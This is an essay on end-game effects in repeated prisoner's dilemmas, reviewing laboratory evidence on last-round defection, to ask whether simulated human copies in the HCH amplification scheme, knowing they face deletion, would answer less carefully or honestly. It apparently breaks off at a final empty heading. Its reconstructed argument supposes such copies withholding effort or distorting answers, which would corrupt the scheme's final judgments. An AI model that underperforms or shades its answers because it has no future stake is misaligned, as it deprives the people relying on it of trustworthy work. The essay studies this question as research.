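# End-game effects: cooperation, effort and honesty when no future interaction remains

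## The question and the terms it needs

An end-game effect is a sharp fall in cooperation or effort in the last round or rounds of an interaction, when participants know the end is coming. Economists and psychologists look for it in laboratory games, in the final period of a job or term of office, and in situations where people can lie without anyone holding it against them later. The usual explanation is that people cooperate partly for the sake of future interactions, so they have less reason to cooperate when none remain.

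That explanation poses a problem for a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Suppose a machine makes a copy of a person. The copy wakes with the person's memories, skills and habits, receives one question, and knows that the machine will delete it after it answers. It must decide how hard to think and whether to write down what it really believes. The original, the living person it imitates, would face the same question with colleagues to meet the next morning and a reputation to protect. The copy would have neither, so it might give a worse answer.

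### Humans consulting HCH

The copy comes from a scheme called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore also ask the machine questions, which it answers by imitating another Hugh, who can do the same. This forms a tree with the original Hugh at the top and copies of him on every level below.

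Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, works through an example. Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, A, B and C. He sends each of them to the machine as a separate question. The copy that receives A is also stuck and asks for three even smaller results. One of the copies below finds its piece easy and returns a proof. The copy working on A then combines the results it has received and reports to Hugh. If Hugh passed his question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and no work would get done. Copies in this setup communicate mostly when the process creates them, by receiving a question, and when it ends them, by returning an answer.

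How long each copy gets is a free choice. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the thinking time, and notes that a copy has to stand frozen while the copies below it work. A third, cousin_it, proposes one day per copy, ten questions each and ten levels. If every copy used all its questions, that tree would hold about 1.1 billion copies, each with a single day. Christiano's guess was that it could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", though he added that most people are less optimistic. (cousin_it was one of them, since a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.)

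Christiano offers the ideal version as a target, because it is the best precise definition he has of "a human's enlightened judgment". Nobody could build it, and he does not suggest that anyone should try. He also defines versions that a machine could run. In one, a prediction algorithm estimates what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm's estimates. Whether such a prediction contains anyone who wakes up and worries about deletion depends on what a copy is.

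*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a closely related idea. A person's considered judgment about a question is the answer they would give after a few days of work with all their normal tools and an oracle, J, that immediately returns their considered judgment about any other question. R is the process in which the person works on a question with access to J. J reflects the person's considered judgment when it gives the same answer as R to every question, so that more reflection would change nothing. A machine could then ask J what it should do and follow the answer.

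### Why a single answer matters

That last step turns the copies' answers into actions, and it depends heavily on each answer. Christiano illustrates this with chess. To learn whether White can win from some position, the person asks, for each possible move, whether White wins from the resulting position, and the copies who receive those questions do the same. If every answer at one level is right, the answer above it is right, and so on up to the opening position. In the same way, a wrong answer near the bottom can make the answers above it wrong.

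Small lapses by individual copies could quickly make the final answer unreliable. A small tree of three levels, in which each copy on the upper two levels asks ten questions, has 111 copies. If the final answer is right only when every copy does its part correctly, and each copy fails independently 1 time in 100, the chance of a right answer is 0.99 to the power of 111, or about 33 percent. If each copy becomes slightly less careful and fails 2 times in 100, the chance drops to about 11 percent.

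In real use, the scheme would include checks, and Christiano describes several. A copy can ask whether its next step might introduce an error, repeat a comparison in a different way, or split the work more finely. He likens the problem to computing on unreliable hardware, where success depends on whether the correcting step removes more errors than it adds. His intuition is that careful people will remove more than they add. That seems reasonable for accidental slips. If three copies answer the same yes-or-no question, each wrong 1 time in 100, and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 3 in 10,000.

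But this works only while the errors are independent, and errors caused by a loss of motive would not be, because all the copies are the same person in the same predicament. If the prospect of deletion makes one of them careless, it probably makes the others careless too, including the ones who do the checking. A shared reason to distort the truth would be worse, because the false answers could all err in the same direction and the majority vote would confirm them. Christiano does make his hope conditional on the human being "suitably prudent and wise", but even if the original has both qualities, the copy may no longer have a reason to use them.

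### The prisoner's dilemma and its last round

Economists study such reasons with games, and above all with the prisoner's dilemma. As the review article *Human cooperation* defines it, two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, and both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The catch is that a player does best of all by defecting against someone who cooperates. In the story behind the name, which a textbook from Green Tea Press retells, the police hold two members of a gang in separate cells and offer each the chance to testify against the other. With the usual prison sentences, the four possible results for one prisoner are these:

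| Payoff | This prisoner | The other prisoner | Years in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation (T) | testifies | stays silent | 0 |
| Reward (R) | stays silent | stays silent | 1 |
| Punishment (P) | testifies | testifies | 2 |
| Sucker's payoff (S) | stays silent | testifies | 3 |

Fewer years are better, so T is worth more than R, R more than P, and P more than S. Any game with payoffs in that order is a prisoner's dilemma, whether the players lose years or earn money. Each prisoner does better by testifying whatever the other does, getting T instead of R if the other stays silent and P instead of S if the other testifies. Two prisoners who care only about their own sentences will therefore both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

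Another version of the game more closely resembles answering questions. Each player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. If both help, each gets b − c; if neither does, both get nothing. A player who accepts help without giving any gets b. The order of the payoffs is the same as before. The copy is only in the helper's position, since careful thought has some cost for it and the benefit goes to whoever asked.

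Economists call a game one-shot when two people play it once and have no other dealings, before or after. Repeating the game changes the incentives. With the sentences in the table, a prisoner who betrays a silent partner saves one year now. If the partner responds by testifying in every later round, the betrayer serves two years instead of one each time, so one later round cancels the gain and a second produces a net loss. Strategic cooperation means cooperating only because of how it affects what others will do later. In the last round there is no later behavior to influence, so a strategic cooperator defects. When both players know the number of rounds, the same reasoning can apply to each earlier round in turn, back to the first, an argument known as backward induction. A last round differs from a one-shot game because the players have a shared past. If one has treated the other well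 for nine rounds, that could matter to some people in the tenth.

The future can give someone two reasons to cooperate, which tend to occur together in ordinary life. One is reciprocity, meaning that the other person will repay them. A neighbour who borrows a ladder today may lend a drill next month. The other is reputation, meaning that other people will learn what they did. A cook who will never see a tourist again may still take care over the meal because the tourist can write a review. Reciprocity can also work without reputation, as when two strangers play ten rounds of a game through a computer and nobody else learns what they did.

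Both reasons depend on the future, but repaying a kindness already received does not. Economists use the term strong reciprocity for the habit of returning cooperation for cooperation even when there is no later round. The distinction matters for the copy because, when it faces deletion, it may have no future but still remember how others have treated it.

### The argument in three premises

Most published doubts about HCH concern other things. Commenters on Christiano's post ask how the recursion ends, or whether the tree might settle on an answer that brainwashes its readers into repeating it. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano wonders whether ordinary adults are clever enough for the scheme, given that a four-year-old clearly would not be.

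One passage in that essay does come close to this worry. Christiano considers training the predictor on random questions, and imagines a person who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a meaningful question about the methodology of science. The person might well conclude that "something fishy is going on". Christiano hopes they would still behave sensibly, but calls this hard to predict and "essentially impossible to test". He links it to problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised with an earlier definition of his. So he had noticed that people may behave differently once they work out what kind of situation they are in, but he does not say that they might stop caring because they have no future.

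The following argument is therefore a reconstruction, which joins the HCH setup to the economists' account of last rounds:

1. People answer others carefully and honestly largely because of future dealings.
2. The copy has no future dealings.
3. No other reason makes up for the reasons that the copy has lost.

Therefore the copy will answer less carefully or less honestly than the original would.

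The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the size of the effect depends on what "largely" means. If future dealings account for a twentieth of the care that people take, the copy will be a little worse than the original, and the checks in the tree might make up for the difference. If they account for most of it, HCH expresses the judgment of someone who has stopped trying. The copy may also become careless without becoming dishonest. Careful work is tiring, so a copy with no reason to make an effort benefits from avoiding it. A lie usually serves a purpose, and it is less obvious what a copy with minutes to live would gain from one.

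Premise 1 is an empirical claim about living people, and the best evidence compares the same people with and without the prospect of future interaction. In laboratory games, an experimenter can announce the last round and measure what changes. Outside the laboratory, final periods of employment and last terms of office allow a rougher comparison. For honesty, the useful studies compare cases where a lie could be discovered with cases where it could not.

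No experiment can settle premise 2, because it depends on what one takes a copy to be and on whom its answer affects. Premise 2 also requires the copy to know its position. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asks about the copy at the bottom of the tree, "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?" A participant who doesn't recognise the last round as the last has no reason to behave differently in it. Some designs supply this information. Ought was a research organisation that studied how to divide hard questions into short tasks. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a chain of workers in which each receives the problem, the previous partial answer and the number of calls remaining, so the last worker in a chain of three sees that no calls remain. In the same taxonomy, HCH is what results when workers may call on further workers without any limit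 on the number.

Premise 3 concerns the other reasons people answer well. Games between strangers who will never meet again are relevant because any cooperation in them must come from something other than the prospect of future interaction. Experiments on lying aversion, the discomfort people feel in telling a lie whether or not anyone can find out, are relevant too. Neither kind of experiment matches the copy's position exactly, because the copy gains less from defecting than a player does but also faces fewer consequences. A player who defects in the last round of a laboratory game takes home money, whereas the copy can't spend anything and gains at most an easier last day. But the player also goes home to friends, a job and the memory of what they did, and the copy doesn't.

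## Why a known last round undermines cooperation

In a finitely repeated game, the same players play the same game a fixed number of times, and they know that number. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two students each choose a high price (cooperate) or a low price (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 60 pfennigs (R). If both defect, each earns 10 (P). If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 145 (T) and the cooperator loses 50 (S). Each student would earn 600 pfennigs from ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 100 from ten rounds of mutual defection.

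### Backward induction over ten rounds

If both players care only about their own money and each knows this about the other, both will defect in round ten. No round follows it, so only the payoff from round ten counts. Defecting earns 145 instead of 60 against a cooperator and 10 instead of −50 against a defector.

Cooperating in round nine cannot keep a partner friendly for round ten, because the partner will defect in round ten whatever happens. The players therefore face the same four payoffs in round nine as in round ten, and both defect again. This removes the reason to cooperate in round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends up with 100 pfennigs instead of the 600 each could have earned.

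Comparing two players' plans shows the same unravelling. Suppose a player expects the partner to cooperate for nine rounds, as long as nobody defects, and then to defect in the tenth. Doing the same earns 9 × 60 + 10 = 550 pfennigs, while defecting one round sooner earns 8 × 60 + 145 + 10 = 635. The partner can anticipate this, and would then do better to defect from round eight. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make the general point that the best reply to a plan of defecting from a certain round is to defect from the round before it.

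The process stops only when both players defect from the start. Economists call a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own plan alone, and here every equilibrium leads to defection in all ten rounds. According to Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), John Nash was apparently the first to notice that repeating the game a fixed number of times does not sustain cooperation.

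Cooperation unravels in a game of a thousand rounds just as it does in a game of ten. What the players know matters more, since each must know which round is the last, know that the other knows it, and so on. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that a very small departure from this shared knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. The argument also requires separate rounds. If two players can switch between cooperating and defecting at any instant during a fixed minute, no instant comes immediately before the end, so there is no last decision to reason back from. Friedman and Oprea describe one theory of such games in which the players cooperate for the whole minute.

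### When nobody knows which round is last

Now suppose that after every round the game continues with probability d. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Someone who keeps cooperating can expect R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Someone who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good as defection if

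R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the students' payoffs, the threshold is 85/135, or about 0.63. A game with that continuation probability lasts 2.7 rounds on average. Selfish players can sustain cooperation even in a game that will probably be this short, because a defector in any round risks losing gains from later rounds. They cannot do so in a game of exactly ten rounds or a thousand. If d is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a cooperator can expect 600 pfennigs while a defector can expect 145 + 90 = 235.

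Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect will still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled laboratory experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it.

Cooperation also fails under an uncertain end if the end becomes too likely. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which R is 2, P is 0 and S is −3, and the continuation probability falls over time towards one half without reaching it. If T is 4, the threshold is exactly 0.5, so the probability always stays above it and cooperation is possible. If T is 5, the threshold is 0.6, and the probability eventually drops below it. From then on, a defector has too little to lose, so by backward induction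 players defect from the first round, even though no round is ever certain to be the last.

For a copy that knows it will be deleted after one answer, d is zero. The condition then holds only if T is no larger than R, but in a prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R by definition.

### Imitating a reciprocator

Backward induction assumes that each player is certain the other is selfish. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) examined what happens if one player slightly doubts this. They wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of a game with a known end.

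Suppose Ann and Bob are both selfish, but Bob thinks there is a small chance that Ann can only play Tit for Tat. A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If Ann ever defects when such a player would have cooperated, both know from then on that she is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, so they defect until the end.

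Ann earns much less if she reveals early that she is selfish. If she defects in round one of ten, she earns at most 145 + 9 × 10 = 235 pfennigs. If she imitates Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, while Bob cooperates throughout, she earns 9 × 60 + 145 = 685. Bob has a reason to cooperate, because Ann will return his cooperation for most of the game whether she is a real reciprocator or only pretending. Kreps and colleagues show that this result holds even if Bob knows Ann is selfish, provided Ann is not sure that he knows. She keeps pretending and he acts as if he believed her, because both of them profit.

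They also prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anybody defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and the size of Bob's doubt but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game even a tiny doubt produces cooperation in most rounds. But the limit is very loose. With the students' payoffs and a doubt of 1 in 10, the proof guarantees that Ann will imitate Tit for Tat only while more than 104 rounds remain, so it guarantees nothing in a game of ten. The four economists point out that the real amount of defection could be much smaller.

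In round ten, the last round, a selfish Ann defects because her reputation is no longer useful to her. She returned Bob's cooperation in earlier rounds only to build that reputation. A genuine Tit for Tat player would cooperate in round ten if Bob had cooperated in round nine.

Whether cooperation is possible depends on what the players doubt about each other. In a second version of the model, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again possible, but only if both players have this doubt. If everyone knows that Ann is selfish, they know that she will defect in round ten. Bob would then defect too, even if he prefers mutual cooperation, because Ann's defection makes it impossible, and the game unravels as before. Even when both players have the doubt, they may fail to cooperate if they do not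 expect cooperation from each other.

Selten and Stoecker object that models like this one predict skilled play from complete beginners, whereas their students had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. That is a good reason to doubt that people work out the strategy by calculation, though they might still learn it by trial and error.

Selfish players can have a reason to cooperate even when everyone knows who is selfish and who is a reciprocator. Ambrus and Pathak (2006), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, show this for a game in which each member of a group can put money into a common pot. Suppose each unit in the pot returns half a unit to every member. A selfish member who contributes one unit loses half of it, but recovers the loss if reciprocators respond by contributing one extra unit in total in later rounds. That may well happen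 with nine rounds left, but it is less likely with one left. It is impossible in the last round, so selfish members contribute nothing then. The model works only if reciprocators respond to a generous act even when they know the motive was selfish.

### Rewards that remain at the end

The prisoner's dilemma unravels partly because its last round can end in only one way. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, studied games in which a single round has several equilibria, or outcomes where no player wants to change their own choice. Suppose the students have a third option, to meet. If both choose it, each earns 55 pfennigs, and if only one does, both get nothing. The best reply to meeting is to meet, and the best reply to defecting is still to defect, so both outcomes are equilibria.

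The students can use this to discipline each other. They agree to cooperate for eight rounds and to meet in the last two, but if anyone breaks the agreement, both will defect until the end. Someone who defects in round eight gains 85 pfennigs at once. In rounds nine and ten they then earn 10 each time instead of 55, which costs them 90. Defecting earlier costs even more. Each student who keeps the agreement earns 590 pfennigs, nearly as much as from ten rounds of cooperation, and the threat is credible because nobody can do better than defect against a defector. (One round of meeting would not be enough, since it puts only 45 pfennigs at stake.)

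The general result is a folk theorem, the usual name for a proof that repetition can support almost any outcome. If each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round, then a long enough game has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible combination that gives every player at least the payoff they could secure if the others tried to minimize it. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later worked out exactly which games qualify. One player with two equilibrium payoffs can be enough to start with, if rewarding and punishing that player makes it possible to reward and punish the next one, and so on through the group.

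Here selfish players need not defect in the last round. They meet if everyone has behaved so far, and neither sacrifices anything by meeting, because each is choosing what is best for them given the other's choice. The theorem would help explain careful work by the copy only if such work were already its best choice in the final round, for example because it enjoyed the work, and then its behavior would need little explanation.

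### Near-optimal play and the chain-store paradox

The economist Roy Radner dropped a different assumption, that players insist on the highest possible payoff. Suppose a player plans to cooperate for nine rounds unless the partner defects, and to defect in the tenth. Friedman and Oprea explain that this plan is attractive because it never earns much less than the best reply. If the partner defects earlier, the player loses 85 pfennigs by not defecting first and another 60 by cooperating once against a defector. With these payoffs, the shortfall is at most 145 pfennigs, or 14.5 per round. Defecting from the start against a partner who would have cooperated for nine rounds gives up 400 pfennigs.

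Players who are content to come close to the best result can therefore cooperate until nearly the end. But 14.5 pfennigs per round probably doesn't count as close when mutual cooperation pays 60. In a hundred-round game the figure would be 1.45, which is easier to ignore. Ambrus and Pathak similarly argue that small departures from selfish calculation explain cooperation only in very long games, while departures large enough to explain it in short games leave no reason for it to collapse at the end.

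Under Radner's approach, whether players cooperate in the last round also depends on when they judge the plan. Cooperating in round ten with a cooperator costs 85 pfennigs, or 8.5 per round when spread over the whole game. A player who judges the plan in advance might accept that loss, but one who judges it in round ten compares 145 pfennigs for defecting with 60 for cooperating. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give an example in which players who judge in advance may cooperate in every round, including the last, while players who judge each decision when they come to it, and tolerate only small losses, defect from the beginning.

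Selten had already raised a more basic doubt about backward induction in 1978. In his chain-store paradox, a company has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the company can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both sides but might deter later rivals. In the twentieth town the company has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore not deter the twentieth rival, so the company will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, which means that the company should never fight and every rival should enter.

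Selten found the logic sound but said that in the company's place he would fight anyway. Most people seemed to share that inclination. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his report that mathematically trained people follow the argument but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He explained this by saying that people make decisions at several levels of rationality, and that seeing the rational solution at one level does not oblige them to act on it.

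Kaneko and Ishikawa offer an explanation for why people keep going in a game where two players take turns to stop or continue and the amounts at stake slowly grow. At the hundredth and last turn, the player gets 203 for stopping and 202 for continuing. Backward induction from that one-unit difference implies that the first player should stop immediately, which leaves each player with 2. In their theory, people who cannot compare such similar amounts continue out of inertia, sometimes through the final turn.

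None of this makes cooperation much more likely in the last round of the students' game. Selten's doubt concerns long chains of reasoning, but a player in round ten only has to see that 145 is more than 60. Inertia could matter more for the copy, which saves only a little effort by being careless, so its choice may be closer to one between 203 and 202.

### How much trust a game of a given length requires

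Most of these explanations leave open how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperation is worth the risk. Embrey and colleagues measure this by comparing just two plans. A conditional cooperator cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for the rest of the game, while the other type of player always defects. The measure is the probability of facing a conditional cooperator that makes both plans earn the same on average.

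They first rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is then g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1, which for the students is 135/50 − 1 = 1.7. The loss from cooperating with a defector is l = (P − S)/(R − P), or 60/50 = 1.2. Over H rounds, two conditional cooperators earn H each. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector loses l once and earns nothing afterwards. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 1 + g once, and two defectors earn nothing. If p is the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator, the two plans are equally good when

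pH − (1 − p)l = p(1 + g), which gives p = l/((H − 1) + l − g).

The table below shows the same comparison in pfennigs. Each pair lists the total from conditional cooperation, then the total from always defecting.

| Rounds | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner always defects | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 or 235 | 40 or 100 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 240 or 175 | −20 or 40 | 0.48 |
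| 3 | 180 or 165 | −30 or 30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 120 or 155 | −40 or 20 | none is enough |
| 1 | 60 or 145 | −50 or 10 | none is enough |

Trusting a defector costs 60 pfennigs once, however long the game is, while the benefit of finding a cooperator grows with each additional round. The risk is therefore worth taking in a ten-round game if at least one partner in seven is a conditional cooperator, but in a three-round game it takes at least four in five. In a two-round game the required probability would be 2.4, which is impossible, so the risk is never worth taking.

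The measure slightly understates the case for cooperating in short games, because it leaves out the plan of cooperating at first and defecting in the last round. Embrey and colleagues note that a player would always earn more by defecting in the last round. In a two-round game against a conditional cooperator, cooperating and then defecting earns 205 pfennigs, while defecting twice earns 155. Cooperating in the first round is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator is at least 0.55. With ten rounds, including this plan lowers the required probability from 0.14 to 0.12.

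A game of one round has no room for this improvement. The formula gives −2.4, which has no meaning as a probability, because cooperation earns less against both types of partner, as the bottom row of the table shows. No degree of trust can make cooperation the more profitable choice. Trust makes defection more tempting, because a player gains 85 pfennigs by defecting against a partner who cooperates and only 60 against one who does not. The same is true in round ten, the last round of a longer game. Nine good rounds may convince a player that the partner will cooperate once more, but a selfish player would take that as a reason to defect.

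The copy has one question to answer, so it is in the bottom row. If the original has been careful only for the sake of later rewards, the copy has no reason to be careful. But we can't tell from the original's record whether that was the reason. In the 1982 model, a selfish Ann and a genuine reciprocator can behave identically for nine rounds and differ only in the tenth. A copy of the selfish Ann would stop trying, while a copy of the reciprocator might answer as carefully as ever, at least for someone who had treated it well. How far premise 1 holds therefore depends on how many people are like each of them.

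## What people do in the last rounds of laboratory games

An experimenter can find out how many people resemble the selfish Ann by announcing the last round and watching what they do in it. Selten and Stoecker did this with 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld, who each played the ten-round game 25 times. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions over an intercom. They also wrote down their reasons for each decision and what they expected the other player to do.

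The players changed partners after every game and believed they would never meet the same one again, though they actually rotated within groups of six. As far as they knew, nothing they did in round ten could affect how anyone treated them later.

### How the students learned to defect

Players needed practice to cooperate. In the first five games, only 18 percent of pairs followed a pattern in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once either had defected, both defected until the end. In the last five games, 96 percent of pairs did.

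Once the students had learned to cooperate, they began to plan earlier defections. In the 13th game they planned their first defection for round 9.2 on average, and in the 25th game for round 7.4. A student who did not plan to defect at all was counted as 11. The average fell in all six groups, but in the last game it still ranged from 5.5 in one group to 9.0 in another.

These figures describe intentions, some of which Selten and Stoecker inferred from students' written reasons and expectations, because a student's own plan never showed in the game if the partner defected first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that the average covers only students whose games followed the pattern, so it might have fallen because that set of students changed. This can't explain much of the shift, however, since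 16 of the 18 pairs already followed the pattern in the 13th game.

Selten and Stoecker explain the shift with a learning model. Each student has a planned round for the first defection and may move it by one round after each game, with probabilities that differ from student to student:

- If the partner defected before the student had planned to, the student moves the plan one round earlier with probability α.
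- If both defected in the same round, the student moves it one round earlier with probability β.
- If the student defected first, the student moves it one round later with probability γ, unless the plan is already round ten.

The reason for the last rule is that a student who defects first in round eight never learns whether the partner would have cooperated in round nine, and may suspect that round eight was too soon. The model fits well, since students had 585 chances to revise a plan and made only 21 changes in a direction that the model excludes.

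In this model, cooperation can unravel even though people only react to their latest game and don't reason backward from the last round. Selten and Stoecker calculated the outcome for a very large population that at first cooperates to the end. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.6, nearly everyone ends up planning to defect in rounds eight to ten if α is 0.449, but in rounds one to three if α is 0.450. Two populations that learn in almost the same way can therefore end up with nearly full cooperation or hardly any.

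Three of the 35 students never planned to defect in the second half of the experiment and wrote that this was a matter of principle. Each gave up 85 pfennigs whenever a partner cooperated through round ten.

### Threshold strategies

In 1993, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported what looked like the opposite trend, with cooperation lasting longer as players gained experience. Fourteen people played 20 ten-round games with changing partners. On average, the first defection in a pair came in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

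To resolve the disagreement, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from 340 participants in five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, and ran a new one at New York University. In all of them, people gradually adopted threshold strategies. Someone with a threshold of seven cooperates for six rounds and defects from round seven onward. If either player defects sooner, this person defects for the rest of the game. In the earlier experiments, the share of play that fitted some threshold strategy rose from 52 percent in the first game to 79 percent in the last.

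Beginners are less consistent. One might defect in round two, return to cooperating in round three, and defect for good from round seven. As players stop making these brief early defections, the first defection comes later on average, even if they also stop cooperating for good a little sooner.

Andreoni and Miller's average combined the two changes. Selten and Stoecker largely avoided this problem because they counted only games in which at least four consecutive rounds of cooperation were followed by lasting defection. Embrey and colleagues re-examined Andreoni and Miller's data and found unravelling there too. Cooperation soon disappeared in the last round. In each of the rounds just before it, cooperation rose at first, then fell once it had become rare in the next round.

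Their own experiment used two sets of payoffs. In both, mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection earned each 39. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the hard version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator got 5. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and most participants played 30 games. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated and the required belief, which is how likely the partner must be to cooperate conditionally for cooperation to be worth the risk.

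| Version | Required belief | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49 | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49 | 45 | 10 | 4 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80 | 88 | 9 | 3 |

In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent and stayed there, while last-round cooperation fell almost to zero. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games played.

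Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because people have more to gain from it. Many researchers have instead assumed that people cooperate more because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds, but the two middle rows are evidence against this. The hard game is twice as long as the easy one, but the required belief is the same in both, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them.

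Recorded conversations also suggest that players think only one step ahead. Kagel and McGee (2016), whose experiment Embrey and colleagues describe in their appendix, had teams of two discuss each choice before making it. The teams tried to defect one round before they expected their opponents to, without considering that the opponents might be thinking the same way.

This unravelling can take a very long time. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and used it to simulate a thousand games. By the end, simulated players in the easy eight-round version still often cooperated in the first round, but only 20 percent did so in round four and 1 percent in round eight. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. The payoffs explained most of the difference. When the simulated players from the easy eight-round version faced the hard payoffs instead,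 their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games.

### How many people would cooperate to the end

The last-round cooperation rate of 3 or 4 percent understates how many people would treat a cooperative partner well. It therefore supports premise 1, the claim that people are careful and honest largely because of future dealings, less strongly than it appears to. In the easy eight-round version, the first defection came on average in round 5.3, so most pairs had stopped cooperating well before the end. A player who would gladly have returned cooperation in round eight usually had a partner who was no longer cooperating. The copy's situation is different because nobody has defected against it when it receives its question.

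In another part of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, people changed partners after every round for 200 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. These strangers cooperated less than the long-term partners did in most rounds, but about as often as the partners did in their final two rounds together. A shared past did not make the partners more cooperative at the end, probably because it so often included a defection. Cooperation among the strangers never died out, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic.

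Last-round cooperation also varies with how much a player gains by defecting. In one of the experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, the same 30 people played eight-round games with four sets of payoffs. In the last round of the final game with each set, 23 percent cooperated under the payoffs that rewarded defection least, compared with 3 percent under each of the other three. More pairs were also still cooperating late in the game under those payoffs, which would account for part of the gap. The copy gains only a little rest by being careless, so its situation is probably closer to the 23 percent case.

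Practice makes the last-round drop much steeper. With another of those four sets of payoffs, 43 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game and 37 percent in its last round. In their final game, 73 percent cooperated in the first round and 3 percent in the last. The copy faces deletion for the first time and cannot try again, so beginners may be a better guide to its behavior than people who have played dozens of games. But it is not a complete beginner, because it has the original's memories, which may include last days at a job or in a town.

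Some people keep cooperating however much practice they get. Mao and colleagues (2017) recruited 94 people online, who played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, the first defection initially moved to earlier rounds, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them a lot of money.

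Such people, who resemble the genuine reciprocator, made up about two in five of the online players but only one in twelve of the Bielefeld students. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to say which figure is more typical. By either figure, a sizeable majority would stop cooperating at some point before the end if the money were the same.

### Very long games and continuous play

The length of a game does not by itself reduce cooperation. When pairs of players in Britain played more than 300 rounds without a break, cooperation declined only in the last few.

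In the experiments so far, players who changed partners often learned to stop cooperating sooner. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) found that players learned to stop later when play was nearly continuous. Students in Bologna played 23 games, each with a new partner, on touch screens that let them switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Each player earned one point per second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, the defector gained two points per second and the cooperator lost two.

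In one version, every game lasted 60 seconds, and the players could see how much time remained. Pairs that had been cooperating stopped an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7.1 seconds before the end in their last five. In 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 seconds to 3.8.

Fast reactions help to explain this. Players who were cooperating with a defector typically switched to defection after about a second and a half. Someone who defects seven seconds before the end therefore earns about three points before the partner responds and nothing afterwards, while seven more seconds of mutual cooperation would earn seven points. Because players had so little to gain from defecting early, they could learn to wait. But they still defected in the final seconds, even though there was no distinct last round from which they could reason backward.

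### Fixed, random and unknown endings

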